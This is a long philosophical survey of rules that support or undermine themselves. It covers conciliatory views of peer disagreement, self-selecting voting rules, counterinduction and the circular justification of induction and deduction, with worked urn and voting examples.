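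Elga needs what Christensen calls a level-connecting principle to exclude this response. Such a principle ties what people believe to what they think it is rational to believe. Christensen doesn't think the response fully solves the problem. Disagreement matters to a conciliatory thinker because it suggests that she has misjudged the evidence, but that suspicion would give her no reason to change her mind unless some such principle were true. Her position is therefore strained, even if it isn't contradictory.

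Suppose Connie has credence 0.99 in a conciliatory view, and her equally able friend Steadman is just as confident that people may stand firm. After talking to him, she drops to 0.5. She now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stood firm and kept her credence at 0.99. If she averages the two views' recommendations, weighting each by her confidence in that view, she moves up to about 0.75. But now she trusts the conciliatory view more, so she should move back down to about 0.62, and so on.

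The philosopher Matt Weiner showed that there is a credence at which she can stop. In a simplified version where both friends start out certain, her credence c in the conciliatory view has to satisfy

c = (c × 0.5) + ((1 − c) × 1),

which gives c = 2/3. So self-doubt need not go on for ever. Christensen still finds the averaging suspicious, because it makes Connie's reasons run backwards. The more weight she gives to the conciliatory view, the less confident of it the formula tells her to be.

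He also objects that Elga's argument would rule out far too much. Suppose someone reaches a conclusion about a complex question after ten minutes' thought, then discovers that many people, most of them smarter than she is, have thought about it long and hard and have independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely she should become less confident. But a principle requiring this could itself be what they disagree about, so Elga's argument would make it incoherent. The argument would do the same to a principle requiring people to doubt opinions they hold because of brainwashing.

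Elga could exempt each of these principles from its own scope. Christensen replies that people arrive at such principles by ordinary philosophical reasoning, which often goes wrong. Someone who stays certain of the partly conciliatory view while better philosophers reject it must think she is unusually reliable on this one topic or got lucky, and she has no good grounds for either belief.

Christensen himself proposes that two sound ideals sometimes conflict. One requires people to respect evidence that they have made a mistake, and the other requires them to keep their beliefs in line with what they think their evidence supports. The two usually work together. A doctor who learns that she is badly short of sleep, and that rested colleagues have reached a different diagnosis from the same tests, should become less confident in her own. But when someone gets strong evidence against the correct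 ideals themselves, she may have to violate one of them whatever she believes. Even a rule that picked out the most rational response to every situation might then recommend some doubt about itself. One drawback of this proposal is that the most rational response may break the laws of probability. If an expert logician wrongly tells someone that a logical truth is false, for example, the listener's most rational credence in it may be below 1. Christensen expects that a theory with room for this kind of modesty will not be simple.

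Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, denies that there has to be a conflict. A person can suspend judgment about whether the conciliatory view is right and still suspend judgment whenever her peers disagree with her, whereas a shopper who needs one toaster can't buy only toaster X and only toaster Y. Littlejohn compares her to lovers who kiss without thinking about the general happiness, yet add to it. He also doubts that the defect Elga describes has much to do with the one that worried Lewis, since applying a conciliatory view doesn't seem to yield an estimate that any rival is more accurate.

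Elga's point about partial loss of confidence is harder to answer. As Littlejohn reconstructs it, the argument needs two assumptions: that someone who rationally believes the conciliatory view could rationally come to believe that she should follow a rival, and that she should then follow it. Littlejohn argues that these assumptions conflict. If what people should believe about methods always matches the methods they should follow, nobody can rationally believe that she ought to follow a method she ought not to follow. So if the conciliatory view is correct, nobody can rationally convert to a rival. Assuming that someone can means assuming that the view is false, which the argument was supposed to prove.

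One way out is to let what rationality requires of each person depend on what that person rationally believes it requires. But then no fixed view of disagreement would be correct for everyone, and Elga's argument would be unnecessary. Littlejohn admits that being dogmatic about a policy of not being dogmatic doesn't sound very plausible. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) defends the conciliatory view as a viable working hypothesis, partly by separating claims about disagreement from claims about evidence of one's own errors in general.

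Bradley (2019), in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, objects to the magazine story on the grounds that a consumer magazine isn't a fundamental method, since readers have other ways to evaluate it. If the editor of *Consumer Reports* knows that a rival has a larger budget and bases its ratings on more evidence, she should advise readers to trust the rival's ratings over her own. Ignoring what she knows about the rival would be ad hoc. The editors' answer to the picky reader would work only if their magazine were fundamental. So Elga has to show that his partly conciliatory view is fundamental, and Bradley finds no argument for that.

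Bradley prefers rules with hedges, such as "believe what people tell you, unless you have evidence against doing so". A hedged rule gives way to evidence against it, which a rule with Elga's restriction ignores. Hedging would also remove the conflict in the lightning example. If Method M recommended X after lightning and a rainbow except when the lightning was a reason to prefer N, it would give only one recommendation.

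Hedges need further hedges, and Bradley accepts that the complete rule, covering every possible body of evidence, may be infinitely long. He thinks a rational person can doubt even that rule. Suppose her only evidence is that something looks red to her, and the complete rule recommends a credence of 0.9 that it is red. A plausible but mistaken informant tells her that the rational response to such an experience is 0.5, and she settles on 0.7. She is now less sure what the rule recommends for the experience alone. But she hasn't necessarily broken the rule, because her evidence now includes the testimony, and 0.7 may be what the rule recommends for both together. Alvin Goldman draws a related distinction in the chapter after Elga's. Someone who hears credible testimony that the visible world is a sham may no longer be justified in believing that she should trust her eyes, even if trusting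 them is correct.

The lightning example supports a weaker conclusion than Elga's. It shows that a method can't coherently recommend replacing itself with a competitor while its old recommendations stand. Certainty about its own correctness is a much stronger requirement. The person who sees something red doesn't need that certainty, since she doubts the complete rule without preferring any rival to it. The horoscope method meets the weaker requirement too. But if Christensen or Bradley is right, good methods sometimes recommend doubting themselves, which the horoscope method never does. Constant self-approval despite strong contrary evidence would then be a reason for suspicion.

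### Voting rules that keep themselves in place

A voting rule could also contain a clause naming itself the winner whenever the options are voting rules. Voting theorists exclude such clauses by requiring neutrality, which means that a rule must ignore the options' labels. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that if voters may have any preferences and unanimous first choices must win, the only neutral rules that always select themselves are dictatorships. Banning self-naming clauses in voting therefore leaves no democratic rule that always selects itself, whereas the corresponding ban in decision theory still allows a rule that seeks the worst.

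Voters judge rules by their outcomes. Suppose a neutral rule picks x from a long list of options. For any other option y, some neutral rival would pick y, and the voters who prefer the rule to that rival are exactly those who prefer x to y. Because the rule is neutral, it must treat the contest between the two rules like a contest between x and y. So it can select itself only if it would also pick x in a two-way vote against each of the other options.

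Majority voting can't always meet this condition. Suppose one voter ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. If a rule picks x, two of the three voters would rather have z. A rival rule that always lets the third voter decide would pick z, so in a majority vote between the two rules, the group would choose two to one to make the third voter a dictator. The same problem arises if the rule picks y or z, with a different voter as dictator. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual rankings extends the difficulty to other democratic rules.

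Koray and Slinko call a rule that fails to choose itself inconsistent because "it rejects itself according to its own rationale". Dictatorship does choose itself, so self-selection is weak evidence that a rule is good. But the result that singles out dictatorship depends on allowing every possible combination of preferences. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that if some option always beats every other in a majority vote, the rule that picks this option selects itself, and is the only rule to do so among those that are neutral, treat all voters alike and respect unanimous first choices.

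Real votes on voting rules are usually between the current rule and one alternative. In 1918, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose to replace a three-round majority system with proportional representation. In 2011, 67.9% of voters in the United Kingdom chose to keep first-past-the-post. Voters in such referendums can't know every question the rule will later decide. In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied constitutions under this kind of uncertainty. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* describes their model, in which each voter has some probability of favouring reform. A constitution is self-stable if, under its own rule for making changes, no alternative gets enough votes to replace it.

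A self-stable rule may need little support, as a small example shows. Eleven voters use a unanimity rule, so a reform passes only if all of them vote for it. Ten of them each have an even chance of favouring any given reform, independently of the others. The eleventh favours only one reform in twenty. Each voter wants as many decisions as possible to go her way. Someone proposes switching to majority rule, under which six votes are enough.

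| Voter | Decisions that go her way under unanimity | Decisions that go her way under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten | 50% | 62% |
| The eleventh | 95% | 62% |

Under unanimity, only about one reform in 20,000 passes, so each voter gets her way almost exactly as often as she opposes change. Under majority rule, a voter gets her way whenever at least five of the other ten agree with her. Ten of the eleven would therefore vote to switch to majority rule, but the switch needs all eleven votes, so unanimity stays. A smaller cut in the threshold would fail too, because the eleventh voter does worse under every threshold below unanimity.

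The unanimity rule has no clause about itself, and it applies to proposals to replace it just as it does to any others. It survives because it makes every change difficult. Koray's theorem doesn't apply to it, since it favours the status quo and so isn't neutral. Majority rule would also survive if it were already in force, because the ten voters do better under it than under any other threshold. These eleven voters will therefore keep whichever of the two rules they start with.

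## Counterinduction: a rule supported by its own failures

The eleven voters can't drop their rule without each other's consent, but someone who makes predictions can check how often her rule has been right and give it up on her own if the record is poor. Defenders of induction, the practice of expecting what has usually happened so far to keep happening, often appeal to its record. They argue that people should keep using induction because it has given them medicines and tide tables.

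The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume explained what is wrong with that appeal. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Logic alone can't prove them right, because supposing that the next loaf will poison them involves no contradiction. Experience can't prove them right either, because every argument from past experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. *The Problem of Induction* (Norton, 2020) quotes Hume's verdict that anyone who argues this way is "evidently going in a circle".

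### Black's argument and its mirror image

In 1954 the philosopher Max Black argued that induction can support itself. Under his rule, if most A's examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B, the next A will probably be B. The A's can be uses of the rule itself on true premises, and being B can mean reaching a true conclusion. If most uses of the rule so far have reached true conclusions, the rule implies that the next one probably will too.

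Black denied that this is circular, since the premise is only about past uses and the conclusion is about a future one. He also thought that the record of past uses is evidence for the rule. Suppose someone has noticed a few successes and cautiously looks for more cases. If the new cases were all failures, they would count against the rule. Black inferred that if they are successes, they must count in its favour.

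Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, replied to Black's defence of induction with an argument that matches it line by line but supports counterinduction, the rule of predicting that what has happened least often so far will happen next. He had found counterinduction in Black's own book, where Black used it against philosophers who praised induction for correcting itself. Black had pointed out that a counterinductive method also revises its estimates whenever new evidence comes in.

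| | Induction | Counterinduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Most A's so far have been B, so the next A will probably be B | Most A's so far have not been B, so the next A will probably be B |
| Premise | Most uses of this rule so far have succeeded | Most uses of this rule so far have failed |
| Conclusion | The next use of this rule will probably succeed | The next use of this rule will probably succeed |

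In each column, the conclusion follows from the premise by the rule in the first row. The same observations make both premises true. In *The Problem of Induction*, a later treatment of the dispute, Salmon gives the example of someone who has met many Italians, most of them dark-eyed. Induction predicts that the next one will have dark eyes and counterinduction predicts light eyes, so one rule succeeds when the other fails. A long run of success for induction is therefore a long run of failure for counterinduction, and each rule's followers can cite it as support for their rule, though only one rule can succeed next time. Neither argument helps someone decide which rule is better, because each works only for people who already use its rule.

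The comparison also shows a gap in Black's point about the cautious investigator. Black assumed that new failures would count against a rule, but for a counterinductivist they count in its favour, and successes count against it.

### An urn with 80% red balls

An urn holds 80 red balls and 20 black ones. Someone draws balls at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. A counterinductive predictor sees eight red balls and two black in the first ten draws, so she predicts black, the colour drawn less often. Red will almost certainly stay ahead, so she will keep predicting black and be right about 20% of the time. An inductive predictor who watches the same draws will keep predicting red and be right about 80% of the time.

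After 100 predictions, 20 of them correct, she asks whether to keep her rule. She can estimate its future success rate as one minus its past success rate, so she expects it to succeed 80% of the time. One more failure would lower the past rate to 20 in 101 and raise her estimate to 80.2%, while one more success would lower her estimate to 79.2%. If she has been betting £1 on each draw at even odds, she has lost about £60, but by her rule those losses are a reason to keep using it.

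A good record would undermine her case for the rule. Suppose the balls alternated in colour, starting with red. After every odd-numbered draw, red would lead by one, so she would predict black and be right. Her rule would make no prediction after even-numbered draws, because the colours would be level. Since all her predictions would have been right, her own rule would require her to expect the next one to be wrong, while also requiring her to expect a black ball.

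The inductive predictor would be in a similar position in that sequence. He would predict red after every odd-numbered draw, always be wrong, and conclude by his own rule that he was about to be wrong again. Induction therefore supports its own use only while its record is good, and counterinduction only while its record is bad. This difference favors induction only if a good record is a sign of good results to come, which the counterinductivist denies.

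### Salmon, Black and Achinstein

Salmon concluded that neither argument supports its rule. An argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true and its rule of inference is correct, and here the rule's correctness is in dispute. As Salmon points out, someone who doubts induction could grant its long record of success and take this as a sign that it is "running out of luck".

In his later treatment, he calls this rule-circularity, to distinguish it from the more familiar circularity in which the conclusion is among the premises. His example from deductive logic uses affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring P from "if P, then Q" and Q. The argument is: if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black; coal is black; therefore affirming the consequent is valid. Both premises are true (the first because coal is black in any case), neither states the conclusion,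 and the argument follows the rule it defends, but none of this is a reason to believe the conclusion.

Black defended his position in *Self-Supporting Inductive Arguments* (1958). As Salmon describes Black's view, a self-supporting argument counts only if there is no independent reason to reject the rule. Affirming the consequent fails that condition because logicians can show that it is invalid, and counterinduction fails it because it is self-defeating. Salmon asks whether the argument for counterinduction would have been a good one until somebody noticed the defect, and whether induction could have a defect that most people have not yet noticed. If we must first use independent reasons to tell good rules from bad ones, the self-supporting argument does not help us tell them apart.

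The philosopher Peter Achinstein thought both Salmon's version of the objection and Black's answer were inadequate, and in 1962 he tried a new way to show that the argument is circular. Black answered within months, and Achinstein replied in *Circularity and Induction* (1963). Much of this exchange was about what should count as circular. Salmon took the "cash value" of the charge to be the parallel in the table, where counterinduction has exactly the same relation to its self-supporting argument as induction has to its own. That parallel holds whether or not either argument is called circular.

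Black still needs an independent reason for rejecting counterinduction, and the obvious candidate is its record of failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* defends rule-circular arguments this way. It recommends accepting a way of reasoning unless there are specific reasons to doubt it, and the chief reason it gives to doubt counterinduction is that it has typically led to false conclusions. That is an excellent reason for anyone who already reasons inductively, but the woman at the urn accepts the same record and takes it as evidence that counterinduction will succeed next time. The reason therefore still relies on induction, even though it is independent of Black's self-supporting argument.

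Other bad rules can be defended with a similar argument. Norton quotes an example from the philosopher Igor Douven, about a scientific community that always infers the worst explanation of its data. Its theories do very badly. The worst explanation of their failure is surely that the community's method is reliable, so that is what the community infers. Norton objects that too many dubious rules can justify themselves, so self-justification leaves open which rule to use.

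### Skyrms's levels

Brian Skyrms, in his textbook *Choice and Chance*, describes a way of arranging the argument so that no rule supports itself. Level 1 arguments are about ordinary things, such as balls in an urn. Arguments at each higher level are about the arguments one level below, and each level has its own rule. If most level 1 predictions have come true, a level 2 argument uses the level 2 rule to conclude that the next one will too, which supports the level 1 rule. A level 3 argument supports the level 2 rule in the same way, and so on without end.

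Skyrms then shows that a counterinductive system can offer a series of the same kind. Its predictions at level 1 have mostly failed, so its rule at level 2 predicts that the next one will succeed. Its predictions at level 2 have mostly failed as well, so its rule at level 3 predicts that the next level 2 prediction will succeed. Each level has the support of the level above it. Avoiding circularity therefore doesn't help anyone choose between inductive and counterinductive systems.

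The urn also shows that the extra levels add little evidence, since both predictors rely on one series of draws at every level. At level 2, the inductive predictor predicts that his next guess about the balls will be right. He has guessed red, so this prediction comes true if the next ball is red, and so do his predictions at level 3 and above. His success rate is therefore about 80% at every level, and the counterinductive predictor's is about 20% for the same reason.

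Salmon had already questioned endless series of this kind, in reply to Black's suggestion that every inductive rule can be justified by another, though not all at once. Testing a rule inductively means asking how often it has succeeded. That question soon leads back to simple counting, and Salmon found it hard to imagine what different inductive rule could come next. Skyrms's levels face a similar doubt, since the rules at different levels seem to be one rule applied to different things.

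### Can consistency rule it out?

If counterinduction led to a contradiction, we could reject it without appealing to its record. In Black's version, the less often something has happened so far, the higher the estimate of how often it will happen in the long run. Salmon said briefly in 1957 that this method leads to contradiction, citing a paper he had published the year before. The simplest formula for such a method, given in his later treatment, is one minus the observed frequency.

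The formula's estimates add up to 1, as they should, when there are two colours but not when there are three. If 80% of the balls so far have been red and 20% black, the estimates are 0.2 for red and 0.8 for black.

| Colour | Observed frequency | One minus the frequency | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Black | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Yellow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 |

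Every ball has exactly one of the three colours, so the colours' long-run frequencies must add up to 1, and estimates that add up to 2 can't all be right. If someone used these numbers as credences about the next ball, she would be willing to pay 30p, 80p and 90p for three bets that each pay £1 if their colour comes up. She would spend £2 and be certain to get back £1.

The last column shows a repair. With *k* colours, the estimates add up to *k* − 1, so dividing each by *k* − 1 (here, 2) brings the total back to 1. The rarest colour still gets the highest estimate, so the repaired rule is still counterinductive. Salmon's 1957 paper contains neither the three-colour sum nor this repair, but Salmon does say there that consistent methods with the same general feature exist, and he cites one that Arthur Burks had described in 1953. Salmon had these consistent versions in mind when he compared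 counterinduction with Black's argument.

A less obvious problem with the repaired rule is that its estimates depend on how the predictor sorts the balls. In the urn with 80% red balls, it estimates 0.2 for red. Suppose she notices that half of the red balls are light and half are dark. She now has three colours, with frequencies of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the rule gives 0.3 for light red, 0.3 for dark red and 0.4 for black. Her estimate for red has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, although she has learned nothing about how often red balls come up. Induction doesn't have this problem, because its estimates of 0.4 for each shade of red still add up to 0.8.

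Salmon developed an objection of this kind in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963). He required that estimates add up properly and not depend on the language used to state the evidence, and argued that rivals to the standard inductive rule then run into contradictions. He also found that the standard rule avoids contradiction only if one restricts the words it may use. The difficulty comes from Nelson Goodman's word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. Induction on "green" predicts that emeralds first examined later will be green, while induction on "grue" predicts that they will be blue. If inductive reasoners may exclude "grue", it is hard to see why a counterinductivist may not settle on a fixed list of colours. Doing so would remove her problem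 with light and dark red.

### Can she be right in the long run?

Salmon's other objection is about accuracy. Suppose that the frequency of red approaches some limit as the draws go on. The standard rule uses the observed frequency as its estimate, so its estimates eventually come within any chosen distance of the limit and stay there. This follows from the definition of a limit, without assuming that the future resembles the past. A counterinductive method has no such guarantee, and Salmon stated in 1957 that its estimates will be consistently inaccurate unless the limit is one half.

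With two colours, the rule's estimates are right in the long run only if each colour comes up half the time. With *k* colours, the repaired rule's estimate for a colour with long-run frequency *p* approaches (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1), which equals *p* only if *p* is 1/*k*. The rule is therefore right about every colour in the long run only if all the colours are equally frequent. In the urn with 80% red balls, its estimate for red settles near 0.2, and further draws keep it there. With the three colours in the table, its estimate for a colour that comes up 70% of the time would settle near 0.15.

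Hacking explains in *Salmon's Vindication* that Hans Reichenbach, whose defence of induction Salmon was trying to improve, required this kind of convergence from any sensible way of estimating. The condition excludes permanent counterinduction, but it is weak because it sets no deadline. Someone could use the repaired rule for the first million draws and the standard rule after that. Her estimates would converge if the frequencies did, but she might still be wrong for the rest of her life.

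A consistent counterinductivist can also reply that her estimates would be wrong if one colour stayed ahead for ever, but that she is certain none will. A small change to a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how she can hold both views. Laplace proposed that if something has happened *N* times and failed to happen *M* times, the probability that it happens next is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *M* + 2). After eight red balls and two black, this gives 9/12, or 0.75, for red. The counterinductivist replaces *N* with *M* in the numerator and gets 3/12, or 0.25.

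These credences are consistent, and they are correct for one kind of urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. After each draw, someone puts the ball back and adds a ball of the other colour. After eight red draws and two black, the urn holds three red balls and nine black, so the chance of red is 0.25, which matches her credence. Whenever one colour gets ahead in the draws, the other becomes more common in the urn, and with probability 1 each colour's share approaches one half in the long run.

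Someone who uses the swapped formula on every urn therefore has the same credences as a person certain that all urns work like this one. She is sure that the long-run frequency of red will be one half, the only limit at which a counterinductive method with two colours gets the right answer. She can accept Salmon's proof and still expect her own estimates to converge on the truth. If she draws a million balls from the ordinary urn and 80% are red, she will still be certain that the colours will even out. Her rule is consistent, and the convergence theorem gives her no reason to give it up unless she already thinks red might stay ahead.

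### What remains of Black's argument

Black claimed that a person who already trusts a rule to some degree can learn, by applying the rule to its own record, that it is better than she thought. He never offered this as an answer to Hume, and he said that anyone who rejects all inductive arguments will also reject inductive arguments for induction. His argument can't justify induction from scratch, because a parallel argument would justify counterinduction too. Salmon thought Black's more modest claim was irrelevant to Hume's problem, and he doubted that Black had shown how anyone could be justified in trusting the rule to begin with.

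The parallel is less effective against the modest claim, because users of the two rules respond differently to evidence that their rule works well. Suppose two people each expect their rule to succeed 70% of the time, and each then finds 90 successes in 100 uses. The inductive reasoner raises her estimate to about 90%. The counterinductive reasoner takes one minus the frequency and lowers his to 10%. Black's modest claim requires that a user can learn from a rule's successes that it is better than he thought, and a counterinductive reasoner can never do this.

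Black cannot use that difference to persuade someone who starts with the other rule. It matters more to philosophers who hold that a rule-circular argument can support its conclusion if the rule is reliable, whether or not anyone has shown that it is. Counterinduction would fail their condition with the urn of 80% red balls, where it is wrong four times out of five.

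## Can an argument that uses a rule support that rule?

These philosophers would let an argument use the rule it defends, but not include its conclusion among its premises. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Braithwaite drew this distinction in 1953 and called the forbidden kind premise-circular. Someone who doubts induction can accept the premise of Black's rule-circular argument and still reject the inference to its conclusion.

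A person can use a rule without assuming, as an unstated premise, that the rule works. Lewis Carroll showed why in 1895 with a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion that follows from them until Achilles adds a third, "if those premises are true, the conclusion is true". Achilles adds it, but the tortoise then wants a fourth premise saying that the first three are enough, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to apply a rule instead of stating it, so a rule-circular argument isn't simply a premise-circular one with a premise left unstated, though it could be just as useless.

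### Haack's proof of a fallacy

Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction is as hard to justify as induction, even though logicians routinely prove that their rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. She compares modus ponens, the rule of inferring B from A and "if A, then B", with the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers A from B and "if A, then B". For example, rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have just gone by.

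Logicians count "if A, then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and as true in the other three cases. Varzi's review of Haack's *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic* sets out how to prove each rule sound from this truth table.

| | Modus ponens | Affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition | A is true, and "if A, then B" is true | B is true, and "if A, then B" is true |
| From the supposition | | If B is true, "if A, then B" is true |
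| From the truth table | If A and "if A, then B" are both true, B is true | If A is true, then if B is true, "if A, then B" is true |
| Conclusion | B is true | A is true |

The proof on the left ends with a step of modus ponens. The premises of that step are a supposition and the line "if the supposition holds, then B is true", and the conclusion is that B is true. The proof on the right ends with a step of affirming the consequent. The premises of that step are the proof's second line (Q) and its third line, "if A is true, then Q", and the conclusion is that A is true.

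Every line on the right except the last is correct. The second line holds because the proof already assumes that both of its halves are true, and the third because a true B is enough to make "if A, then B" true. Someone who already affirms the consequent will therefore find nothing wrong with the proof. A critic will say that the last step is invalid. Haack answers that the proof was meant to establish the validity of that kind of step, just as the proof on the left was meant to establish the validity of modus ponens. Salmon's argument about coal made a similar point, but it was easy to dismiss as a trick with an irrelevant premise. Haack's fallacious proof is harder to dismiss that way because it starts from the same truth table as the good one.

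The truth table shows which rule is bad. When A is false and B is true, both premises of affirming the consequent are true and its conclusion is false, while modus ponens has no such case. But this argument is different from the two in the table, and it doesn't use affirming the consequent. A person who rejects the fallacy on these grounds has learned nothing from either rule's proof of its own soundness.

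### Tonk

Arthur Prior invented an even worse example in 1960. Some logicians held that we can give a word like "and" or "or" its meaning just by stating when one may introduce it and what one may infer from a sentence containing it. For instance, a rule for introducing "or" lets us infer "A or B" from A, and a rule for using "and" lets us infer B from "A and B". Prior combined these two rules in a new word, "tonk", so that we may infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". We can then infer "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white", and conclude that the moon is made of cheese.

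A user of tonk can prove in the same way that the tonk rules are sound. She can also give a more respectable-looking proof, which has exactly the same form as the textbook proof for "and". Logic textbooks say that "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. She says that "A tonk B" is true if and only if (A is true) tonk (B is true). Now suppose that "A tonk B" is true. Then (A is true) tonk (B is true), so by her second rule, B is true.

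Since the tonk rules prove everything, they also prove that both they and modus ponens are unsound. Affirming the consequent has the same effect when added to ordinary logic. Any true B makes "if A, then B" true, and the fallacy then lets us infer A, whatever A is. In both cases, the proof that the rule is sound would have been available however bad the rule was.

Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, points out that the rules of ordinary logic don't justify the rules of every other logic, and would no longer justify themselves if someone added further axioms to them. A soundness proof for modus ponens could therefore have failed, which is some reason to be glad that it succeeds. But Huber accepts that rival systems of logic can also justify themselves in a circle, so we need another way to distinguish between them.

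### Explaining to people who already believe

In a 1973 lecture, Michael Dummett distinguished arguments meant to persuade from arguments meant to explain. Someone who explains why there are two high tides a day isn't trying to convince anybody that there are. As Varzi describes Dummett's view, induction needs an argument that persuades, but deduction needs only one that explains. People already accept modus ponens, and a soundness proof explains why it works.

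Haack replied in 1982 that general acceptance doesn't make a belief justified, because otherwise every universal prejudice would be justified. If people do need persuading, a circular explanation won't persuade them. And users of a rival logic can offer each other explanations that are just as circular.

A follower of Dummett could answer that nobody can explain why affirming the consequent is sound, because it isn't. That seems right, and it excludes Haack's fallacy, but only by requiring the proof's conclusion to be true, which the proof itself can't show. Dummett's distinction gives soundness proofs a legitimate use for people who have settled in some other way that the rule is sound.

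### Rules that are in fact reliable

Externalists in epistemology hold that a belief can be justified by a fact the believer is unaware of, such as the reliability of the process that produced the belief. James van Cleve applied this to induction in 1984. He argued that most of the inductive inferences he had drawn from true premises had true conclusions, so most inductive inferences from true premises do. If induction is reliable, he held, this argument justifies his belief that it is, even though he hasn't first established its reliability.

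Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, makes two objections to the argument itself. First, its premise is probably false, because people on their own are poor inductive reasoners. They see patterns in noise and credit a chance recovery to whatever treatment they were trying. Second, the argument has no definite rule to support. The fact that most examined A's were B's rarely justifies a conclusion about all A's unless one chooses the A's and B's carefully, and van Cleve simply assumes that people know how to do this.

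Norton also thinks externalism is the wrong kind of theory for the task, because it makes the means of justification inaccessible by definition. This is unfair to van Cleve. Externalists say a reasoner doesn't need access to what justifies her, but they allow that she can have it.

The more serious limitation is that van Cleve's defence is conditional. An inductive reasoner can say, "If my rule is reliable, my argument justifies me in believing that it is." A counterinductive reasoner can say the same about hers, and on van Cleve's view both would be right. They differ only in whether their rules are reliable, and neither argument settles that. Job de Grefte, whom Norton quotes, claims more modestly that if reliability is sufficient for justification, inductive beliefs can be justified even though no argument for induction exists. This claim is easier to defend, but on this view reliability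 justifies those beliefs without a circular argument.

### Rules that give a word its meaning

Paul Boghossian looked for a condition that identifies the good rules of logic without simply calling them reliable. In work published from 2000 onwards, he argued that people may use a rule without first justifying it if having some concept requires following that rule. For example, someone who never used modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and "if A, then B", wouldn't have the concept "if". On this view, a thinker can't be at fault for using modus ponens before she has justified it, since without it she couldn't ask whether it is justified. A rule-circular argument for modus ponens may then use the rule and increase her justification for it.

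Tonk is an obvious difficulty, because its two rules are supposed to give it its meaning. Boghossian answers that they fail to give it any. The first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true whenever A is true, and the second requires it to be false whenever B is false. If A is true and B is false, "A tonk B" would have to be both true and false, so no truth table fits. Tonk also fails a related test that Nuel Belnap proposed in 1962, under which a new word should not allow anyone to prove new conclusions in which the word doesn't appear.

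Either test excludes tonk for a good reason, but not because tonk lacks a proof of its own soundness. Some harmful concepts also seem genuine. Dummett's example was "Boche", an abusive term for Germans. If someone was German, people who used the term inferred that he was a Boche, and from that they inferred that he was cruel. Boghossian therefore had to add that the concept must not be defective, which requires a further standard for concepts.

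Timothy Williamson objected that understanding a word doesn't require following a particular rule, because an expert can understand the word and reject the rule. For example, the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens in 1985, and nobody doubts that he understands the word "if".

The defence also gives little help with induction. "Rational" may be the best candidate for a concept that requires induction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that being rational means proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence, and that this amounts to reasoning inductively. But he distinguished whether induction is rational from whether it will succeed. A woman who keeps betting on black at the urn could agree that she isn't "rational" in this sense and still expect to win.

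### No prior doubt

Memory is hard to check without using memory. An experimenter who tests her recall has to remember the results, as Frank Ramsey noted in 1926. William Alston argued in 1986 that she can still learn that her memory is reliable. She can be justified in believing what she remembers without first being justified in believing that her memory is reliable, so she can use her memories to compile a record of its successes. Michael Bergmann added in 2004 that this circularity is a problem only if she starts out doubting her memory, in which case she needs evidence from another source to find out whether the doubt is correct.

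This fits the way people react to such arguments. Giving one's word is a silly answer to a charge of lying, but most people trust a friend's word without a second source. The problem is that a person may lack doubts for bad reasons. A reader who believes her daily horoscope on every subject has no doubts about it, but her lack of curiosity shouldn't put her in a better position than a worried astronomer.

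Neither Alston nor Bergmann has to accept that it does. Alston also required the source to be reliable, and Bergmann, who is also an externalist, can say that the horoscope reader's beliefs were never justified. On this view, a circular argument is harmless when doubt is absent, but whether someone's beliefs are justified depends on reliability or something like it. Alston later conceded that an argument of this kind would vindicate any way of forming beliefs, however irresponsible. He instead gave practical reasons for keeping the ways of forming beliefs that are firmly established in a society, and a circular argument cannot supply that condition either.

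### What basic rules can rest on

All four defences respond to a real problem. If every rule needs a supporting argument, the rule used in that argument needs one too. The chain goes on forever, returns to a rule already used, or stops at a rule with no argument behind it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any attempt to justify a rule as basic as modus ponens has to use the rule itself. A ban on rules that lack non-circular support would therefore exclude modus ponens, induction and memory along with affirming the consequent and tonk. Hardly anyone can accept that, and a critic who proposed the ban would be reasoning with banned rules.

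But critics of rule-circular arguments can accept that people are entitled to use modus ponens, and deny only that the soundness proof is what entitles them to. Haack's pair of proofs supports only that denial. It leaves open whether basic rules have some other kind of support or need none.

Huber thinks that deduction and induction can support each other. Haack had objected that an inductive case for deduction would be too weak, because it would show only that deduction usually works. Huber replies that inferences that follow the rules of ordinary logic have never led from true premises to a false conclusion in any case that people have been able to check. The simplest kind of induction then supports the conclusion that they never do. For rules that go beyond ordinary logic, people have found counterexamples whenever they have tested one. The wet street is a counterexample to affirming the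 consequent, and it is enough to distinguish that fallacy from modus ponens. Induction therefore supports the conclusion that all such rules have counterexamples.

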